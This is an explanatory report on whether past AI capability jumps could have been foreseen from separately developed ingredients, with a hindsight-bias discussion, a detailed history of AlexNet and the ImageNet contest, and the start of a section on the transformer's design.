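# Could past AI capability jumps have been foreseen from their separate ingredients?

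## What it means to foresee a capability jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved partly in small steps and partly in sudden advances. Several of the sudden advances came when researchers combined things that other people had made for other reasons: graphics chips for video games, photographs labelled by hand by paid workers, and decades-old learning algorithms. Many of these inputs were public before the advance, so an observer could in principle have foreseen it. Finding out whether anyone did requires reading what people wrote at the time.

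This report examines six advances: image recognition in 2012; the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017; large language models between 2018 and 2020; chatbots in 2022; mathematical reasoning from 2024 to 2026; and computer hacking in 2026. Whether they could have been foreseen matters for AI safety because governments and companies want early notice of dangerous abilities. If those abilities also develop from ingredients that are already visible, watching the ingredients might give that notice, but it might equally produce a long list of alarms, nearly all of them false.

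### Basic terms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and sends a new number to the next layer. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters, far too many to set by hand.

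Training sets the network's parameters. The network receives an example, say a photograph of a dog, and produces an answer. An algorithm compares this answer with the correct one and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of repetitions, the network usually does well on new photographs. The collection of examples is called the dataset. For image recognition, somebody has to label each photograph correctly, so large datasets are slow and expensive to build.

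A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Benchmarks make progress visible. But according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, critics often object that a high score can overstate how well a system performs in real use, especially when the test is narrow or easy to game.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. This suits it to drawing video-game scenes, which requires working out the colour of many dots at the same time, and to neural networks, whose multiplications have much the same form. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 100 trillion FLOP per second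 does about 8.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in a day.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". Nobody needs to label the text for training, because it already contains the token the model has to predict. The model can also write by predicting one token after another.

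### Ingredients and their combinations

An ingredient is an input to an AI advance (hardware, a dataset, an algorithm or a tool) that people developed separately from the other inputs. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists several ingredients of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, including GPUs, Google's image search and an Amazon marketplace for small paid tasks. He credits AlexNet's three creators with the "final assembly". Inputs can be divided more or less finely, since a GPU is itself an assembly of older inventions. One workable choice is to count anything that people at the time could buy, download or look up under a single name as one ingredient.

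The economist W. Brian Arthur built a general theory of invention on the same idea. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argues that inventors solve problems by combining existing technologies, and that each new technology can then become a part of later ones. He calls this combinatorial evolution. One of his examples, from the magazine article *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, is GPS, which combines satellites, computing chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks. Another is the laser printer, which he describes in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009). Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox, wanted a printer that could produce images and change the size of its type, which the line printers of the early 1970s could not do. Computers, lasers and photocopying drums already existed, and Starkweather had a computer steer a laser beam to paint the page onto the drum.

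Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, also tested the theory in a simulation. They gave a computer one primitive logic circuit and had it wire copies together at random. They also gave it a list of useful functions, from very simple ones to binary addition. Whenever a random circuit performed one of these functions, it became a building block for further rounds. Most combinations did nothing useful. After a few hundred steps the first simple functions appeared, and after about a quarter of a million the system had produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never appeared. The result suggests that an advance may depend on people meeting smaller needs first and happening to create its parts, much as people who wanted better games paid for the GPU.

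The theory is weaker as a guide to the future. If every technology is a combination of older ones, an observer learns very little from the fact that some AI advance was one. Arthur writes that all future technologies will derive from present ones, "though we cannot say exactly how". The theory also holds that some inventions exploit a natural effect that somebody must first discover, which makes prediction even harder. Radar needed radio transmitters and receivers, but it also relied on the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, which a complete list of parts would have left out.

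The number of possible combinations is a further difficulty. A field with 50 available ingredients has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs, 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. A laboratory that tried one triple a week would need about 377 years to try all the triples. A fifty-first ingredient would add 50 pairs and 1,225 triples.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because nobody searches blindly. Starkweather began with a need and looked for parts that would meet it, so he never had to consider most of the parts available. But even if experts can dismiss 99 triples in 100 at a glance, 196 remain. A failed trial doesn't rule out a triple either, because the same three ingredients may work five years later with faster chips or a larger dataset. This is one reason it is easier to name a promising combination than to say when it will work.

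### Jumps in score, in efficiency and in use

A capability jump is an improvement well above the earlier trend on a stated measure. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden progress in many technologies, the research group AI Impacts measured jumps by extending the old trend and calculating how many years early the new result came. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted a jump of more than 10 years as moderate and one of more than 100 as large.

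Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence was weak. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a jump of three, four or six years, depending on whether one tracks the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal, and the earlier trend covered only two years. All three figures fall short of a moderate jump on this scale, even though AlexNet is a famous advance.

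Jumps in AI are commonly measured in three ways. A jump in score means that a system solves more of a benchmark than the trend implied. A jump in efficiency means that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sharply, though the best score may not change. A jump in public use means that many more people take up a system, which can happen with little change in the underlying model, for example because somebody has made it free and given it a convenient website. Image recognition in 2012 was a jump in score, the transformer was largely a gain in efficiency, and the chatbots of 2022 stand out mainly for how many people used them. Forecasts need sorting in the same way, because correctly predicting a model's benchmark score is different from predicting that the public would want to talk to it.

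### The four-step foresight test

"They saw it coming" can mean several things. The four-step foresight test separates them by asking what a dated text, one that somebody wrote before the advance, actually named:

1. the ingredients;
2. their combination, meaning that these ingredients would work together;
3. the result, specifically enough that a reader could check it;
4. the date, or at least a period with an end.

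In an invented example, programs that transcribe medieval handwriting have for years improved by two percentage points a year. In 2019 a new program cuts the share of misread words from 30 percent to 8 percent in a single year. That is 11 years of progress in one year, ten more than expected, so the jump is ten years. The program has three ingredients: scanners that libraries had bought for copying land registers, transcriptions by amateur family historians, and a training method from speech recognition. A search of the archives turns up four earlier texts.

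| Invented text | Ingredients | Combination | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 survey with a chapter on each of the three ingredients | yes | no | no | no |
| 2016 talk proposing to train the speech method on the scans and transcriptions | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2017 grant application making the same proposal and expecting fewer than 10 percent misread words | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2018 column expecting fewer than 10 percent misread words by 2020, without saying how | no | no | yes | yes |

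No text passes all four steps. The lead time from the first text that named the combination to the advance itself is three years, from 2016 to 2019. The 2018 columnist has the best claim to a correct prediction but explained it least well, and may just have been lucky. The 2016 talk would have been useful to someone who wanted a warning, since it described something they could watch or try out, though not how urgent the matter was.

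The example could include a fifth text, in which another speaker in 2016 promises the same success with Babylonian clay tablets by 2020, and nothing comes of it. This is a false alarm, meaning a forecast or warning of an advance that did not come, or did not come in the stated time. Someone searching backwards from the 2019 success would probably never find this text.

### Hindsight bias and the missing failures

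The test requires dated texts because people are poor judges of what they would have predicted. Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then estimated, from the account, how likely each outcome had been.

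Students who did not know how the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. The average for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who thought it had. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons over four events. Believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

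The students also rated how much each fact in the account had mattered. On a seven-point scale, the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who did not know the ending, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. It is easy to make the same error when looking back at AI. Once researchers have trained a famous network on a GPU, the GPU seems like the obvious component to have watched, and people forget the dozens of others that led nowhere.

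Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told it. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union before he made them. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. A researcher's claim in an interview to have "always known" that neural networks would succeed is therefore weak evidence of foresight, even if the researcher is honest.

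Researchers still disagree about how strong hindsight bias is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of the original work and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. Writing predictions down in advance made no difference to how expected the scientists found their results, and Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Dated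 texts are still worth using, because they are easy to use and remove the need to guess how far anyone's memory has drifted.

Selection can make a lucky forecast look insightful, even if it is dated and specific. Fifty ingredients make 1,225 possible pairs. If 1,225 people each publish a forecast in favour of a different pair, and one pair leads to an advance, one of them will have predicted it exactly without any insight. Readers can discover this only by looking at the other 1,224 forecasts. A fair test therefore has to count the forecasts that failed, but in practice the count will be too low, because authors reprint their successes and let the rest go out of print.

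Choosing famous advances as cases also creates a selection problem. AI Impacts found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, but warned that it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so that share is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The six AI advances considered here are likewise all combinations that worked. They can show how much warning the written record contained before a success, but finding out how often similar warnings led to nothing would require studying failures too.

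## Image recognition in 2012: neural networks, graphics chips and ImageNet

Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet contest wrote programs to recognise objects in photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error rate of 15.3 percent for the winning entry, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winner was a neural network, later called AlexNet, that ran on graphics chips made for video games and learned from more than a million labelled photographs. Its basic design was over twenty years old. By the end of 2009 anyone could look up the design, buy suitable chips and obtain the photographs, but nearly three years passed before a team combined all three and won.

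### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

In the 1960s researchers could train a network with one layer of adjustable weights but not one with several, because changing a weight in the middle affects the output in complicated ways. Backpropagation solves this problem. After the network gives an answer, the algorithm starts at the last layer and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It uses these results and the chain rule from calculus to do the same for the previous layer, and continues back to the first. One pass gives a correction for every weight. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular.

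Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, used backpropagation to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with his system, which at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. A version he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. Such networks did badly on larger and more complex images. By 2008 many researchers had moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, which separate two categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin on either side.

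A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image. Each detector, or filter, is a grid of weights, say three by three. The program places the filter over the top left corner, multiplies the nine pixel values there by the nine weights, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. If the weights in the left column are negative and those in the right column are positive, the sum is large where a dark area lies to the left of a bright one, so the feature map marks vertical edges. Backpropagation sets these weights during training.

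A pooling step then shrinks each map, often by keeping only the largest value in each small square, so that the network can still detect an edge that has shifted by a pixel or two. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Several layers later, some units respond to whole parts of objects. In the final layers, every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, and the last layer produces a score for each category.

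Reusing filters greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights per filter and about 35,000 in total. The layer has 290,400 units, and the image consists of 150,528 numbers. If each unit had a separate weight for every number in the image, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

A single photograph still requires about 105 million multiplications in the first layer alone, 363 for each of the 290,400 sums. But none of these sums depends on another, so a GPU with hundreds of small processors can work on hundreds at once. Neighbouring sums also use many of the same numbers, so the chip can load a number once and reuse it. This saves time because fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than multiplying them. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics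 Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) describes a program that uses each pixel 128 times after loading it once.

### CUDA and ImageNet

GPUs had been on sale since 1999, but they were awkward to use for anything other than graphics. Until 2007, programmers had to translate their problem into graphical operations, and the resulting code was hard to write and debug (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). The chipmaker Nvidia removed this obstacle with CUDA, a platform it announced in late 2006 that lets people write programs for its GPUs in an extension of the common programming language C.

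Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. He wasn't thinking of neural networks, according to Understanding AI. Investors doubted that there was a market, and Nvidia's shares had lost 70 percent of their value by the end of 2008, though that was a terrible year for the whole stock market. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, so anyone using them to predict advances would have seen interest fading right up to AlexNet.

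The photographs came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who started work at Princeton in 2007. Li had built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that recognition programs tended to do better with larger and more varied collections. She now wanted a dataset that covered every kind of object people commonly encounter. She took the categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. Removing verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns left about 22,000.

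Google's image search supplied candidate photographs, but a person had to check each one. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to about two years and allowed three people to look at each of the 14 million images in the finished dataset. ImageNet itself combined parts that others had made for their own purposes. Li published it in 2009 and in 2010 started an annual contest that used a smaller set of 1,000 categories.

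### AlexNet's design and result

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters. It has one more layer than LeCun's 1998 network and a thousand times as many parameters. Understanding AI found few other architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. Most of the new work went into making such a large network trainable.

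Older networks passed the sum each unit calculated through an S-shaped function such as the hyperbolic tangent. This function is almost flat for large inputs, so a unit in that range receives only tiny corrections. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead used rectified linear units, which change a negative sum to zero and leave a positive one unchanged. In a test, a smaller network with these units reached a 25 percent error rate in a sixth of the training steps it needed with an S-shaped function.

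Each of the team's two Nvidia GTX 580 cards had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each card and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The network trained for five to six days, going through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times.

Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to train 60 million parameters without overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training examples and then doing poorly on new ones. The team cut shifted sections out of each photograph and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training example. Because a unit can't rely on particular other units being active, it has to learn something useful in many combinations.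 The team reported that the network overfitted substantially without dropout.

The contest's main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning 15.3 percent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, which would still have won by eight percentage points. On the photographs from the 2010 contest, AlexNet's error rate was 17.0 percent. That year's winner had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best result published after that contest and before AlexNet was 25.7 percent.

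### What people wrote between 2006 and 2011

The idea of running neural networks on graphics chips is older than CUDA. Schmidhuber (2021), in the anniversary article *2011*, lists a 2004 program that made ordinary networks 20 times faster and a 2006 one, by Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues, that made convolutional networks four times faster. Two of AlexNet's three main ingredients, convolutional networks and graphics chips, had been combined six years before it. But a fourfold speedup cuts a month of training to about a week, which isn't enough to make a network a thousand times larger practical to train.

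CUDA made the gains much bigger. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet would have, took about a day instead of several weeks. The four published networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. As a reason to expect that size would help, they noted that in some language tasks, simple models that learned from vastly more data had beaten sophisticated ones. They wrote that graphics processors could "revolutionize the applicability of deep unsupervised learning methods", in which networks learn from images without labels. Many researchers at the time thought unsupervised learning was essential for networks with many layers, but AlexNet won using only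 labelled photographs.

Scherer and Behnke came much closer in December 2009. They trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, and for one large network a training step took 34.1 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia GPU and 3,751.8 on an ordinary processor, which made the GPU 110 times faster. Across networks of various sizes, the speed-up ranged from 95 to 115 times. These figures somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the program on the ordinary processor ran as a single thread. They wrote that the ability of convolutional networks to categorise objects in high-resolution photographs was largely unexplored, since training would take weeks. They planned to test it with several GPUs and datasets of high-resolution natural images, and already had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each.

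Apart from the name of the dataset, this is nearly a description of AlexNet. But it contains no prediction of success, and their reported accuracy gave little reason to expect it. Their network had an error rate of 8.6 percent on NORB, a benchmark of small greyscale images of objects, while LeCun's group had reached 5.9 percent in 2004 with a convolutional network and a support vector machine.

Hinton was recommending the chips in the same year. His group had trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA, and the quality of the results surprised him. In a *New Yorker* interview quoted by Understanding AI, he recalled telling a conference of a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asking Nvidia for a free one and being refused. He was speaking more than a decade later, so the exact wording may be unreliable. His advice also covered only the pairing of GPUs with neural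 networks.

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) supplied the missing evidence on accuracy. Its convolutional networks trained on GPUs in days instead of months and set records on three benchmarks, with error rates of 0.35 percent on handwritten digits, 2.53 percent on NORB and 19.51 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories.

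The four-step foresight test gives these results:

| Text or statement | Ingredients | Combination | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GPUs and large networks, but unlabelled images | in part | no | no |
| Hinton's advice, 2009 | GPUs and networks | in part | no | no |
| Scherer and Behnke, December 2009 | yes, without naming ImageNet | yes | no | no |
| Cireşan and colleagues, January 2011 | GPUs and convolutional networks | in part | no | no |

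The lead time was two years and ten months, counted from Scherer and Behnke's paper. An observer who read it would have known which experiment to watch for, but not that it would cut the error rate by two fifths, or that it would happen in 2012 rather than in 2010 or 2020.

### The four contests before ImageNet

Cireşan's networks also won four public contests, whose dates determine how much evidence the field had before AlexNet. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a Computer History Museum article, places all four in 2011. Schmidhuber, who led Cireşan's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, gives dates from May 2011 to September 2012. The organisers' pages support the longer period, though not every date he gives.

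Schmidhuber dates the first win, in a contest on reading Chinese handwriting, to 15 May 2011. For the second, on German traffic signs, he gives both 2 and 6 August 2011. The earlier date is more plausible because, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Schedule*, the organisers planned to determine the winner in a session at a conference that ran from 31 July to 5 August. For the third, on tracing nerve cells in microscope images of a fruit fly larva, he gives both 1 March 2012 and May 2012. Both have a basis, since ImageJ's *Segmentation of neuronal structures in EM stacks challenge* lists 1 March as the deadline for results and 2 to 5 May as the dates of the conference.

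The fourth contest, on finding dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue, is the only one that may have been decided after ImageNet. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, dates the win to 10 September 2012, but the timetable in IAPR's *ICPR 2012 Contests* lists the announcement of results at a conference on 11 November. The ImageNet organisers sent preliminary results to participants on 8 October and released the full results on 13 October (ImageNet 2012, contest page). Vision researchers could therefore have known of three wins before AlexNet, two of them from 2011.

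The traffic-sign contest was the clearest warning. In its first stage, in January 2011, the top 13 entries all came from IDSIA and from Pierre Sermanet, who worked with LeCun. Both used convolutional networks, although IDSIA's best entries combined them with hand-designed features. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* show IDSIA at 98.98 percent correct, Sermanet at 98.97 and human test subjects at 98.81. On the final dataset, IDSIA's networks scored 99.46 percent and the humans 98.84, according to the benchmark's *Results*.

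These wins didn't change computer vision, which Hsu attributes to the smaller datasets. The contests were also much narrower than ImageNet. The traffic-sign contest had 43 kinds of sign, all designed to be easy to tell apart. The nerve-cell contest supplied 30 training images, and the cancer contest used tissue from only five slides. Banks had known since the 1990s that convolutional networks could do well on a narrow task, so another narrow success was weak evidence that they could recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Cireşan's networks still got about one in five of the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10 wrong, even though it had only ten categories.

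The audience may also have mattered. Cireşan's group won contests at conferences on neural networks, document analysis and medical imaging, but did not present at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, until the summer of 2012. Vision researchers had created the ImageNet contest for their own field, and AlexNet beat their methods at it. Even so, Hsu reports that veterans of the field were unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October.

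### Missed combination or sensible doubts

Many of Li's colleagues doubted ImageNet because they thought the algorithms of the day wouldn't benefit from so much data. In 2007 a mentor told her that she had "taken this idea way too far". The first two contests seemed to prove the doubters right. Support vector machines won both, with only a slight improvement on existing work in 2010 and hardly any further improvement in 2011, when fewer teams entered. Li writes in her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, that she began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

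Neural networks had an even worse reputation. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". They don't name the paper, but it was very probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which LeCun's group had submitted to CVPR 2012. Farabet and colleagues used a convolutional network to label every pixel of a scene, and reported record accuracy on three datasets at about ten times the speed of competing methods. If the prologue describes the reviews fairly, the reviewers were judging whether the work explained vision, which good scores could not show.

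A reader's comment below the Understanding AI article suggests that the conventional wisdom was right and the field hadn't overlooked an obvious combination, because AlexNet's components didn't work until somebody combined them. A good deal of evidence supports this. ImageNet did little for support vector machines, and LeCun's small networks had failed on complex images. A large network without a large dataset would have overfitted, since AlexNet nearly did so with 1.2 million photographs. Without GPUs, a training run of five or six days would have taken more than a year, judging by Scherer and Behnke's speed-up.

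But this defends the doubters only where they doubted single ingredients. Networks on GPUs were already setting records by January 2011 without ImageNet, so at least one pair of ingredients worked. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, many vision researchers also held the stronger belief that a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images just from examples and their names. That was a prediction about all the ingredients together, which nobody had tried at this scale. In three years of ImageNet contests, Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network.

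Another team could perhaps have built a network like AlexNet sooner. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on Nvidia's GTX 480 than on the GTX 285, the card that Scherer and Behnke had used. If AlexNet had slowed down by a similar factor, training it on two of the older cards would have taken roughly two to three weeks instead of five or six days. The older cards had less memory, but one of Scherer and Behnke's eight-card machines had more in total than AlexNet's two cards. This rough estimate ignores the difficulty of splitting a network across eight cards, but it suggests that hardware alone doesn't explain the delay.

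Dropout might explain part of it. Hinton's group published the technique only in July 2012, so no text from 2009 could have listed it as an ingredient. Schmidhuber objects that neither dropout nor rectified linear units is necessary to win vision contests, and points out that both have much older forerunners. His group's four contest wins support him for small datasets, but they don't show that a network with 60 million parameters could have learned ImageNet without dropout. AlexNet won by a wide margin, though, so a weaker version without dropout might still have won.

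*Technology changes fast*, a programmer's newsletter, is more sceptical, arguing that perhaps nobody outside very niche academic fields could rationally have predicted the rise of neural networks. A rational forecaster, in its sense, would also have predicted failure if the networks had failed. This seems right for 2006, the year the newsletter starts from: CUDA had barely appeared, ImageNet didn't exist, and a comedy website for programmers could use a neural-network expert as a punchline. It is less convincing for 2011. By then a specialist could read Scherer and Behnke's plan, download ImageNet and see that convolutional networks matched people at recognising traffic signs. This evidence didn't justify confidence in a large jump, but it made a strong case for running the experiment.

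One specialist did draw that conclusion. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, an idea researchers later formalized as scaling laws. ImageNet was far larger than any earlier image dataset, so it was the obvious place to test this. Hsu reports that Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try it in 2011. Krizhevsky had already written a fast GPU program for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10. Hsu's account dates from 2025, and Hinton, Krizhevsky and others helped check it, so hindsight may have made Sutskever's belief sound firmer than it was. Still, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, which suggests he thought the idea had a chance. He used a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, so the cost of equipment can hardly have stopped other teams.

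## The transformer in 2017: attention, parallel chips and careful engineering

The transformer is a neural network design for handling sequences, such as the words in a sentence. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it for translation in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and developers later used it for large language models. The researchers assembled it mostly from published parts, much as the AlexNet team had done. The newest part was less than a year old, whereas AlexNet's main ingredients had been available for almost three years.

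### Recurrent networks and their bottleneck

Before 2017 the leading translation systems used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers, the hidden state. It calculates each new hidden state from the previous one and the current word. The most popular kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, has extra units that control what the summary keeps and drops. A translation system used one such network, the encoder, to read the source sentence and another, the decoder, to write the translation.

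Recurrent networks handle distant words badly. *Transformer*, a Google blog post by Uszkoreit (2017), gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Only the last word, "river", shows which kind of bank is meant, and a recurrent network has to process every word in between before it can connect the two. The more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it. A slide in Polosukhin's (2017) talk *Attention Is All You Need*, named after the paper, describes the hidden state as a single bottleneck for both local and global information.

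Recurrent networks are also slow to train because they can't compute the tenth hidden state until they have the ninth, so a GPU can process only one word of a sentence at a time. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, says in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed* that when an LSTM multiplies one list of numbers by a matrix of weights, the chip spends 99 percent of the time reading the matrix from memory. Processing many sentences in parallel lets the chip use each read for all of them, but their intermediate results fill the memory, which limits model size and sentence length.

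Several researchers had already tried to remove recurrence. ByteNet (October 2016) and ConvS2S (May 2017) applied convolutional filters, small pattern detectors used in image recognition, to text, and could process all the words of a sentence at once. But each filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so combining information from distant words takes several layers.

### Self-attention with three words

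Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in 2014. For each word their decoder produced, it calculated how much weight to give every word of the source sentence. Self-attention applies the same kind of weighting among the words of a single sentence.

Each word starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network multiplies it by three matrices, whose weights it has learned in training, to produce a query, a key and a value. The query is roughly a description of the information that would help to interpret the word. The keys are what the network compares it with, and the values contain the information that the words pass on. The whole calculation fits in one formula:

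Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d<sub>k</sub>) V

Q, K and V are tables of the words' queries, keys and values, respectively, with one row per word. QK<sup>T</sup> contains the dot product of every query with every key. To calculate a dot product, the network multiplies the matching numbers in the query and key and adds up the results. The number d<sub>k</sub> is the length of a key. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total.

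Consider the phrase "the river bank", with invented vectors of two numbers, where "bank" has the query (1, 2):

| Word | Key | Dot product with (1, 2) | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | (5, 5) |

Suppose the first number in each value stands for water and the second for money. The new vector for "bank" is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.18 × (5, 5), or about (8.2, 0.9). The word's own value, (5, 5), was split evenly between the two meanings, but the new vector is almost entirely about water. In a trained network, the numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

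"River" would have influenced "bank" just as directly from forty words away. The network can also calculate the new vectors for all the words at the same time, using matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, a self-attention layer needs on the order of 50 × 50 × 512 ≈ 1.3 million operations. A recurrent layer needs about 50 × 512 × 512 ≈ 13 million, in 50 consecutive steps. With vectors of this size, self-attention needs more operations than a recurrent layer when a text has more than 512 words, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

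Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d<sub>k</sub>, a seemingly minor step that they suspected large models needed. Their keys had 64 numbers. If those numbers are random with a variance of 1, the dot products have a standard deviation of 8, and softmax then tends to give nearly all the weight to one word. A small change in the query hardly alters these weights, so the network gets almost no signal to learn from. Dividing by √64 = 8 prevents this.

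Each layer also runs eight attention heads side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that different heads can pick up different relationships. Self-attention alone doesn't account for word order, so "dog bites man" would be the same as "man bites dog". The network therefore adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. The decoder blocks each word from attending to later ones, so it can train on a whole sentence at once without access to the words it has to predict. It still produces translations one token at a time.

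### The borrowed parts

| Part | Year | Its job in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between source and translation | 2014 | lets the decoder consult every source word |
| Translation data from the WMT 2014 contest | 2014 | 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs |
| Adam, a training algorithm | 2015 | adapts the size of the correction to each parameter |
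| Residual connections | 2016 | add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
| Attention without a recurrent network | 2016 | shows that attention can do more than assist an LSTM |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | keeps the numbers in each vector within a steady range |

The transformer also uses dropout and rectified linear units, both familiar from AlexNet, and it trained on GPUs that anyone could buy.

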